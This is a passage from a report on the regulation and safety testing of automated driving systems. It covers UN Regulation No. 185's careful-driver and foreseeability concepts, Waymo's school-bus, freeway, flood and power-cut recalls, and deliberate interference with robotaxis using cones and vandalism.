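The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before braking starts, which is the first term. It shrinks by another 2.9 metres while the braking builds up and by 0.7 metres under full braking, until both cars are moving at the same speed. In total, the gap shrinks by 10 metres from the moment the other car counts as cutting in.

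If the gap at that moment is 11 metres, the model driver avoids the collision with about a metre to spare. The collision is therefore preventable, and an ADS that hits the other car has failed. If the gap is 8 metres, the model driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 18 km/h, assuming the other car has moved far enough across to be in the way. This collision is unpreventable, so an ADS that has it does not break the rule.

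The ADS would not have left such a short gap itself. The 2021 text, as reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, requires it to stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front at 60 km/h. The driver who cuts in removes most of that distance, and the model determines how much of the resulting danger the ADS must handle.

For a full assessment, testers simulate many combinations of gap and speed and mark those in which the model driver crashes. They then test the ADS on the same combinations to see whether it avoids more collisions or causes new ones. As Wang and colleagues describe, the regulation applies the same procedure when the car ahead brakes and when it leaves the lane (a cut-out), which may reveal a stationary obstacle.

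### How good the model driver is

A machine should be able to respond much faster than 1.15 seconds. An ADS that started to brake after half a second, with the same brakes, would need a gap of only 6.4 metres. It could avoid the collision in the 8-metre example, but the rule does not require it to. The human standard is a reasonable minimum for a first approval, but it becomes less useful for telling good systems apart as they improve.

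The response time is also cruder than NIEON's, because it stays at 1.15 seconds however the other car moves across. The 2022 amendment added an alternative, the fuzzy safety model, in which the driver can start braking gently as the risk grows. In recorded near-crashes, real drivers braked rather differently from both models, and one of the models generally braked later than they did. Exactly where the line falls between preventable and unpreventable crashes is therefore partly a matter of convention.

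De Gelder and Op den Camp propose a more gradual way to judge whether a collision is preventable. They simulate each cut-in many times, varying how the human driver responds, to get a probability of collision between 0 and 1. An authority could then call a collision preventable if, say, 95% of skilled drivers would avoid it. The authority would have to choose that percentage, but everyone could see what it chose.

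### Estimating what is foreseeable

For "foreseeable", de Gelder and Op den Camp start from traffic data. They list the categories of scenario that can occur in the ODD, such as cut-ins, and count how often each one occurs per hour of driving. They then estimate how its details vary, such as the gap and the speed of the other car. The foreseeable range is the set of values that satisfies

(scenarios per hour) × (share of scenarios outside the range) = ε

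where ε is the rate of unforeseeable scenarios that the authority will accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets five cut-ins per hour and the authority accepts one unforeseeable cut-in every 1,000 hours. Only one cut-in in 5,000 may then fall outside the range, and the developer has to prepare for all the others.

Some earlier methods kept the most typical 99% of values. In this example, the car would meet a cut-in outside that range every 20 hours, which is often enough to be foreseeable. Counting per hour corrects this by making the range wider for common scenarios than for rare ones.

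The hard part is estimating the extremes, and De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest two ways to do it. One places a small bell curve on every observed scenario and adds the curves together. This requires no assumption about the overall shape of the data but gives little information beyond the most extreme cases observed. The other fits only the extreme values, using the generalized Pareto distribution, a curve that statistical theory predicts for them. This method can extend beyond the data, but it is harder to use when a scenario has several features, because there is no obvious way to decide whether a scenario with a short gap is more extreme than one with a high closing speed.

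For the same reason, the equation usually has more than one solution. A developer could leave out the shortest gaps or the highest closing speeds and still meet the same ε. Two teams with the same recordings could therefore prepare for different scenarios, and a team could deliberately leave out the ones its car handles badly.

An hourly threshold can also look stricter than it is. If an unforeseeable cut-in happens once every 1,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would encounter ten a day. Many would end without a crash, but an authority that sets the threshold for a single car should consider how many cars the manufacturer intends to sell.

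### What the definition leaves out

A team can estimate a frequency only for a category that somebody has thought of. If nobody has listed "pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car", the equation gives no range for it, however many hours of traffic the team has recorded. The definition excludes such unknown hazards, and a developer might argue that they are not reasonably foreseeable because they are missing from the data. The definition also excludes deliberate attacks.

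In ordinary language, an event can be rare and still foreseeable. Most engineers, if asked, could foresee that a person might end up under a car, even without knowing how often it happens. Waymo's engineers follow this broader meaning when they add variations they have never seen in their driving data but consider plausible. Their approach covers more, but it depends on the engineers' imagination, and an authority cannot check it with a formula. A sensible rule would use traffic data to set the minimum range and still require the developer to look for hazards beyond it.

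### The status of Regulation No. 185

The forum adopted the new rules in two votes because its members belong to two different agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, describes the votes. In one, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part and unanimously approved Regulation No. 185. These countries recognize one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a vehicle approved in one can sell it in the others without further checks. In the other vote, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same requirements to a 1998 agreement as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition.

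Regulation No. 185 had probably not taken effect by December 2026. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted it, told AFP that he expected it to enter into force in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the date about a month after the vote, but January is more plausible because members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object. The EU will probably bring the regulation into its own approval system, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary.

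### How an approval works under the new regulation

Under the draft regulation's central principle, the manufacturer has to show that its automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The regulation has few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative explained in March that it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

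An authority audits a company's safety management system, meaning how the company finds hazards, decides whether software is ready and responds to incidents. Such an audit might have exposed Uber's weak safety management before the Tempe crash.

The safety case is the manufacturer's argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's commentary, contrasts it with a single performance figure required of every vehicle. For cut-ins, a manufacturer might claim that its car avoids every collision a careful driver would avoid. It would support the claim with traffic data on how people cut in, thousands of simulated cut-ins, and enough track runs to show that the simulator is accurate. The auditor can challenge each step, for example by asking why the data contain no motorcycles.

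The evidence must come from simulation, closed-track tests and driving on real roads. Regulators then check whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, so the problem of defining "foreseeable" remains. The draft gives some guidance on what other road users may do, including a table of pedestrian, cyclist and animal behaviour. In May, the working party discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, and some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects.

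Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must keep monitoring them, record safety-relevant data and report significant events to the authorities. This monitoring and reporting may be the most important part of the regulation for unknown hazards, because audits and tests cannot cover a scenario that nobody has considered. It works only if the manufacturer notices the event and, unlike Cruise after the dragging, reports it fully.

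### Who defines the careful driver

Regulation No. 185 uses the competent and careful driver as a general standard and does not tie it to one model. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they interpret the standard and allow for national differences, and it does not presume that any one approach is better. The British proposal in the same document mentions both comparison with a reference driver and approaches based on the vehicle's behaviour. Waymo could presumably offer NIEON or ReD as its reference driver, while a competitor might choose a slower one.

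This flexibility is hard to avoid in a rule that covers everything from motorway trucks to city taxis. No one has a validated model of a careful driver for all the situations these vehicles face, and a poor official model could hold back better ones. But the flexibility also lets the manufacturer partly set the standard its own vehicle must meet, so the quality of the approval depends on whether the authority has people who can recognize a weak reference driver.

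### Gaps that governments are still discussing

By October 2026, governments were already listing problems for the next round of work. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 had no matching method of assessment, and some assessments had no matching requirement. It also raised questions about the state in which a vehicle should come to rest after a fault or a collision, a decision that Cruise's software got wrong. Another British paper suggested rules for how an ADS should behave when expected remote assistance does not arrive.

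Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the entire driving task from perception to decision. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's mistake or find its cause. Auditors would also struggle to check for an unsafe default like the one Uber had written into its software, because there may be no separate prediction module to examine. The European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Unlike one driver's error of judgement, a fault in shared software can appear in thousands of cars on the same day.

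### The American and Chinese approaches

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a model before sale. NHTSA can investigate a model after it goes on sale and press for a recall. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* explains that many of the federal standards concern the vehicle and its equipment, and that the agency has examined 81 of the standards to see how they apply to automated vehicles. States decide whether driverless services may use their roads, and California strengthened its powers over these services in 2026.

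The American vote for the UN rules did not change this system. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting a new global regulation into its national rules, but it may decide that it cannot and explain why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. In July 2026 it proposed topics including safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, and it is taking comments until July 2027.

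Self-certification lets a company improve its software without waiting for official approval, but it gives the public less protection against a company that judges itself too leniently. It also depends heavily on information about what happens on the road. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and in 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation asked to renew that requirement in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information.

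China has moved closer to the UN approach while keeping its own rules. Its representative said at a January 2026 meeting that the corresponding Chinese regulation was based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

### Fixed tests or a safety case

A fixed official test makes vehicles comparable. If two cars face the same cut-in at the same speed and only one avoids the collision, a buyer can understand the difference without reading a safety case. The *ALKS Technical Report* (2022) from Zenzic, a British organization for self-driving vehicles, describes a trial rating for lane keeping systems based on cut-ins and cut-outs. The testers chose these partly because consumers and lawmakers can easily understand them, and partly because manufacturers may already perform similar tests for regulators and for Euro NCAP, the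 European crash-rating programme. A fixed test also sets a public minimum that companies must meet regardless of their own safety arguments.

The same familiarity encourages developers to tune their systems to known scenarios, as Zhang and colleagues warned. A perfect score also would not have revealed the jaywalking fault at Uber or the dragging fault at Cruise. Because the systems are so complex, the European Union's earlier rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to supplement the tests with documents showing that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk.

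A safety case can cover far more, but it makes comparison difficult and gives a persuasive writer an advantage. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the new rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

Authorities should keep some fixed tests within the broader approval. They could publish the range of speeds and gaps but choose the exact values on the day, so that manufacturers would gain less from tuning for individual cases. They could also commission a red team with access to the safety case to look for scenarios its writers missed. The audit under Regulation No. 185 gives authorities a chance to ask for such a search, but a manufacturer that has just finished its safety case has little reason to volunteer for one.

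## School buses, closed freeways and flooded streets

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars drove past stopped school buses, into closed freeway lanes and onto flooded roads. They also blocked streets in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic signals. A driving instructor could have predicted these situations. Waymo announced remedies for the school buses, the freeways and the floods, but more incidents followed in each case.

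Developers try to prevent this with regression testing. They run new software through situations that earlier versions failed and ones they handled well, to check that a repair works and that later changes have not undone it. The most detailed public evidence about these failures is in the recall reports that NHTSA publishes. Waymo writes the reports, so the causes in them are the company's own diagnosis.

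### The August 2025 release

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a bus that was letting students off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove down the length of the other side, past the extended stop arm.

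NHTSA learned of the incident from the news media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. Then a software release dated 20 August changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and it drove on to clear the path. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first incident that Waymo traced to the fault came on 22 September,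 when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then carried on. (This may not be the Atlanta incident, since the car there stopped.)

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. The increase suggests that cars had sometimes passed them before the August release too, for other reasons. The citations also suggest other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 there alone by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Fixing this fault was therefore unlikely to stop every violation.

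Waymo had clearly foreseen stopped school buses, and its software already had instructions for them. The August release broke behaviour that had mostly worked. Regression tests built only from old failures would probably have missed this, because the earlier software did not have the fault. Waymo also needed to rerun scenes that its cars normally got right, such as waiting a full minute behind a bus while children cross. In a letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked for every test and simulation related to the behaviour (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), so Waymo's answers should show whether it ran such scenes before the release.

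### Violations after the update

On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to issue an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

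Austin's school district did not think the problem was solved. It told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, although some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. In a letter that Government Technology quoted, the district described a car driving past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away while school buses were loading and unloading. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

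An incident on 12 January 2026 certainly came after the update and had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus that stopped on a four-lane Austin street at about 7:55 a.m. with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus from behind.

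The stationary Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus, and then a worker in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans. No crash occurred.

Up to that point, the car had done better than the people around it. The ADS was uncertain enough to ask for help, and as in the Cruise crash, that uncertainty should have kept the car stopped. Instead, one wrong answer sent it past the bus. A safer design would treat the answer as one piece of evidence and keep the car still while its cameras could see a flashing light or an extended arm. Waiting a little longer would barely delay the trip, whereas driving on could kill a child.

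Remote assistance staff also make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that they answer wrongly once in 200 questions about school buses and the fleet asks 1,000 such questions a week. The cars would then get permission to pass five active buses a week, however good the driving software was. Testers could estimate the error rate by mixing recorded scenes into the staff's normal work without telling them. Some scenes should show other drivers ignoring the bus, because a stream of passing cars can make an active bus look inactive.

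### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy for a recalled defect was adequate. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

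The query does not establish that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, points out that the total number of incidents is confidential. Without the total and the dates, it is hard to tell from a "majority" how often cars were passing buses before and after the update. The August software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the update and the query.

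Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in those nine weeks and 60 afterwards. If the 60 were spread over the 50 weeks up to the query, the weekly number fell by almost three-quarters. If they all happened by the end of March, when the citations apparently stopped, the weekly number fell by less than a third. In both cases, the number per mile fell by more than the weekly number if the fleet was driving more.

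Waymo's statement is encouraging but hard to interpret. A car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and a school district or police force pursues it. The bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms, which many buses lack. The first incident Waymo traced to its August release did not lead to a citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The percentage of active school buses the cars passed, out of all those they encountered, would be a much better measure. NHTSA asked in its December letter how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, so the agency may already be able to calculate this rate.

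Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally. That comparison helps estimate the added danger to children, but it is a poor standard for the software. Waymo rejected the average driver as a benchmark for collision avoidance, and it should do the same here by comparing its cars with a driver who knows the law and stops for every bus.

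### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first incursion listed in its recall report came about five months later.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Number | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 incident | Passed a ramp closure sign and entered a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 incidents | The same |
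| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 cars | Drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way |
| 5 November | US Route 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 cars | Entered an active construction closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | 1 car | Tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic |

After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its operations handled closures. The May incidents followed within a month. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade recalled seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance while the car sped up. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

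Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets and filed a recall for 3,871 vehicles in June. The amended July version, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes for the May incidents. In some cases the ADS did not recognize the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. For instance, a car closing fast on a slow truck might drive through a gap between cones to avoid it. These causes need different repairs, because better recognition of cones does not help if the software will still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

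Waymo's recall for this defect covers its fifth-generation software from March 2022 onwards, whereas the school-bus fault arrived with a recent update. Road works are among the most predictable obstacles on a freeway, and the Phoenix closures were planned. Waymo therefore foresaw, or should have foreseen, such closures before it opened freeway service to the public, but its cars handled them badly.

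### The July return and the November incidents

In the first version of the recall, which NHTSA published in June, Waymo promised improvements in general terms. By July it could say that the new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. The software also responded better to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Outside the car, Waymo had found better ways to identify planned closures and had given remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that entered one.

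Waymo reported that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Passengers probably had to wait longer, since MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. On 30 July, Barmann expected Bay Area service to resume within days (*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

About 14 weeks later, three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. The next day, another car came up to a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow down and hold back the vehicles behind them. It tried to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

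The Burlingame incident is the clearest case here of a failure that recurred after a repair. The quiet weeks after freeway service resumed had offered little reassurance, because the service had previously run for about five months before the first incident in the recall report. Neither the DMV nor Waymo had published the cause by 18 November. It may have been a gap in the new software, an unusual layout of cones, or a closure missing from Waymo's information.

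The traffic break is better described as a related hazard that the repair had not covered. According to the recall report, the improved response to emergency vehicles applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an open road with no cones or workers. If Waymo limited the improvement to possible construction zones, it addressed the circumstances of the May incidents more than the general need to obey police who are controlling traffic.

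The cars also tend to fail in groups. Five incidents occurred in Phoenix on one day, seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and three entered the closure near Burlingame. Human drivers who approach a confusing closure make different mistakes, and most of them get through. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same place. But a fleet can share information in a way that human drivers cannot, so when the first car enters a closure, the company could route every other car away from it within seconds. Doing this reliably would have prevented at least some of the entries near Burlingame, unless the three cars arrived almost together.

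### California's order and its new powers

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in the state. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, MyNewsLA reports. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed incidents on 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

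Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides that same day in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company continued to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Service on city streets was unaffected, and Waymo said in November that it was serving over half a million trips a week there. By 18 November, neither Waymo nor the DMV had announced a date for the return to freeways.

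In 2023 the same department suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. The Waymo order is narrower and in effect removes freeways from the ODD. This fits the evidence better than a full suspension would, because the incidents the order cites all happened on freeways. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the order and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He also pointed out that it would hurt Waymo's airport business.

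To return, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their ODD. Published accounts of the order include no required number of test runs or pass mark, so the DMV will have to judge whether the evidence is thorough enough.

California had already strengthened its rules in 2026. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes three changes:

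- Police can cite the company that owns a driverless car for the car's traffic violations.
- Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds.
- Emergency officials can electronically order a company to move its fleet out of an area, or keep it out, within two minutes.

A company whose vehicles violate such an order may have its permits restricted or suspended.

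Each rule would help with some of these failures. Citations create a public record of violations that cause no crash, which is how Austin documented its school-bus problem. The two-minute order could keep the rest of a fleet away from a fire or a freeway closure after the first car had gone in, but the first car would still have to recognize the cones itself. A road crew may also have no emergency official on site to issue the order, and a car going 60 miles per hour covers two miles in two minutes.

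### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its automated driving system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the defect could cause its cars to slow without stopping after they detected such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's software.

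Waymo's engineers had evidently foreseen floods, since the software could recognize one, but they had not made the car stop in every case where stopping was necessary. The software may have behaved differently on fast roads because a car that stops there may be hit from behind. A sensible compromise would be to start slowing earlier and warn the traffic behind, but the car must still stop before water that it may not be able to cross.

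Waymo responded on the same day by narrowing the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. About two weeks later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). The first restrictions had not been enough. They relied on predicting where water would collect, but a blocked drain can flood a street that no map marks as dangerous. Narrowing the ODD is a reasonable way to reduce risk quickly, but cars still need to be able to stop when the forecast is wrong.

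In the school-bus, freeway and flood cases, at least some of the cars detected what mattered but gave priority to something else. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, made a similar point about freeways. WFTV reported that he told a television station that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". Tests that measure only whether the ADS detects a bus or a puddle would miss this kind of fault. To find it, a tester has to put two instructions in conflict, such as keeping out of the way and staying put, and see which one the car follows.

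### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a fire caused a large power cut in San Francisco and traffic signals went dark. Waymo cars stalled at the signals and blocked streets, in one case holding up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics.

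Of the four problems, this one comes closest to an unforeseen condition. A single dark signal is a routine fault, and drivers are expected to treat the junction as an all-way stop. The tests may not have included many dark signals at once. Dozens of stationary cars can keep fire engines out of a district, whereas one car that stops for a minute at a dark signal is a nuisance.

Remote assistance could become a bottleneck in the same way. If 500 cars each reached a dark signal every two minutes and asked for help, they would make 250 requests a minute. If each request took a worker 30 seconds, the company would need 125 people working continuously. With only 50, 150 requests would go unanswered in the first minute, and the queue would keep growing. These numbers are invented, but any company can substitute its own. It should also find out what its cars do when they get no answer, which Britain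 raised as an open question during the UN talks.

Testers would have to simulate hundreds of copies of the car driving through a district with all its traffic signals off, because testing one car at a time cannot reveal this problem. In the simulation, they would also limit the number of remote assistance staff, slow the mobile network, and send fire engines through the streets. A smaller drill with real staff would show whether they can clear a route by hand.

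### What to rerun on every release

Counting collisions would not have revealed most of these failures. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus fault, and the freeway incursions of 5 November caused none. Under the pass rule in Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing, a car that drives past a bus without hitting anybody gets the same score as one that waits. These scenes therefore need separate pass conditions.

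| Recorded failure | What testers should vary | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | Direction of approach, length of the stop, other drivers passing, a wrong answer from remote assistance | The car stays put until the lights are off and the arm is in |
| Closed ramp or freeway lane | Missing signs, spacing of cones, a closure absent from the map, a slow truck in the open lane | The car stays out, or slows at once if it starts inside the zone |
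| Police traffic break | Number and position of patrol cars, with and without road works | The car stays behind the patrol cars |
| Flooded road | Depth, speed limit, traffic close behind, no weather warning | The car stops before water it may not be able to cross |
| Dark traffic signals | Number of signals and cars affected, slow or absent remote assistance | Junctions and emergency routes stay clear |

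Replaying the original recordings is only a start. The earlier formula for miles without a failure also works for encounters. Let R be the chance that a car enters a closure when it meets one. If the new software handles n encounters without a failure, the highest value of R that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − R)^n = 0.05

Waymo's recall report lists 13 incidents between 11 April and 18 May. If the repaired software passes all 13, n is 13 and R could still be as high as 21%. That limit is optimistic because the engineers studied those incidents while making the repair, so the 13 are not an independent sample. To show that R is below one in a thousand, the car would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. At a rate of one in a thousand, a fleet that met 200 closures a night (another invented number) could still enter one every five nights.

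Simulation can produce 3,000 variations of a closure overnight, provided that the sensor data for cones, signs and lights are realistic. Some of the variations should stay hidden from the engineers. An adversarial search could then look for the hardest ones, for example by moving the cones and the truck until the gap looks as passable as possible. Any scenario the ADS fails is added to a permanent list of tests that every later release has to pass, including releases unrelated to construction zones. The August 2025 release, for example, changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour, and the ADS then handled school buses worse.

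The last stage has to be on real roads, with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo is already driving freeways this way. The DMV could pick the closures for these drives from the state's schedule of road works, without telling Waymo in advance which ones it will count. If the specialist takes over before the car reaches the cones, the encounter should count as a failure unless Waymo can show that the car would have stayed out of the closed area.

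## Deliberate interference with vehicles and their sensors

After its cars drove through cones into closed freeway lanes, Waymo had to make them avoid driving through cones more reliably. But anyone with a few cones can trap a car that won't drive through them. In Denver, where Waymo began driverless service in September 2026, one man had trapped its cars this way about 30 times by late November. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that he would stop his Toyota in front of a Waymo car, set cones around the Waymo and throw eggs at it.

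In an ordinary safety test, engineers check how a car copes with other people's mistakes. When they test for deliberate interference, they have to check whether the car keeps driving safely or, if it can't, stops somewhere safe.

### Cones, vandalism and trapped riders

Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group of anti-car activists, was already using the Denver man's method in July 2023, when its members were putting traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an NPR report, describes a car that switched on its flashing lights and would not move until someone came to remove the cone. The group did this dozens of times in a few months. Fortune (2023) explains that the group's "Week of Cone" came just before a state hearing on letting both companies carry passengers around the clock, which the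 state later allowed.

The activists had a safety argument as well as a political one. The city's police and fire departments had counted 55 cases in six months of driverless cars obstructing rescue work, for example by blocking firehouse driveways. But a car stopped with a cone can also be an obstruction. According to Mission Local, the group stopped a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street one evening. In the activists' experience, a company crew could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

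Other people have done more damage, setting cars on fire during riots, slashing tyres and leaving graffiti, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). The Denver eggings cost Waymo only about $2,000, mostly for cleaning. Waymo wanted charges in seven of the cases, but the district attorney's office saw no crime because the cars were undamaged. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that in early December it was still unclear whether the police could charge the man.

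Some of the cars had riders inside. One rider, Jeff Hunley, filmed the Denver man and said he was "more shocked than scared", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. In San Francisco in May 2026, two vandals shattered the windshield of a stopped Waymo car late at night while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, writes Barmann (2026) in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle.

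A locked car protects its passengers from thrown eggs, but it traps them when someone is breaking the glass. A human driver might have reversed or driven off. Outsiders can't tell whether Watson's car had a clear way out, because Waymo refused to give him the video.

### Why a car that always yields can be exploited

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to explain why pedestrians can easily make cautious cars yield. It treats crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does. The payoffs in this table are invented, with the pedestrian's listed first in each cell and the car's second.

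| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 1, 0 | −100, −50 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Let p be the chance, in the pedestrian's mind, that the car will drive on. Crossing is then worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

Waiting is worth 0, so she should cross only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%. Human drivers may be drunk, distracted or impatient, so she might put p at 5% and wait. If she knows the car will always yield, p is close to zero and she crosses every time.

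Designers can't easily avoid this. As Maclean's explains, a car that hits a pedestrian creates enormous legal problems for its maker, so companies have a strong reason to make the car stop whenever necessary. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, he expected this strategic disadvantage to slow driverless cars in urban traffic and perhaps hold back their adoption. In the guest post *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked by 2050.

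The argument depends on pedestrians being able to recognize a driverless car, a condition that The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* takes from the paper. If they couldn't, and human drivers failed to yield 5% of the time, about four-fifths of all cars would have to be driverless before p fell below 1%. But today's robotaxis are easy to recognize by their roof sensors and empty driver's seats, so the argument can apply even while most cars still have human drivers.

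This is a model, not a measurement, and Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz that he had not yet tried stepping in front of such a car himself. The pedestrian in his model only wants to cross, after which the car can go, whereas the Denver man wanted the car to stay where it was and so gained more the longer it waited.

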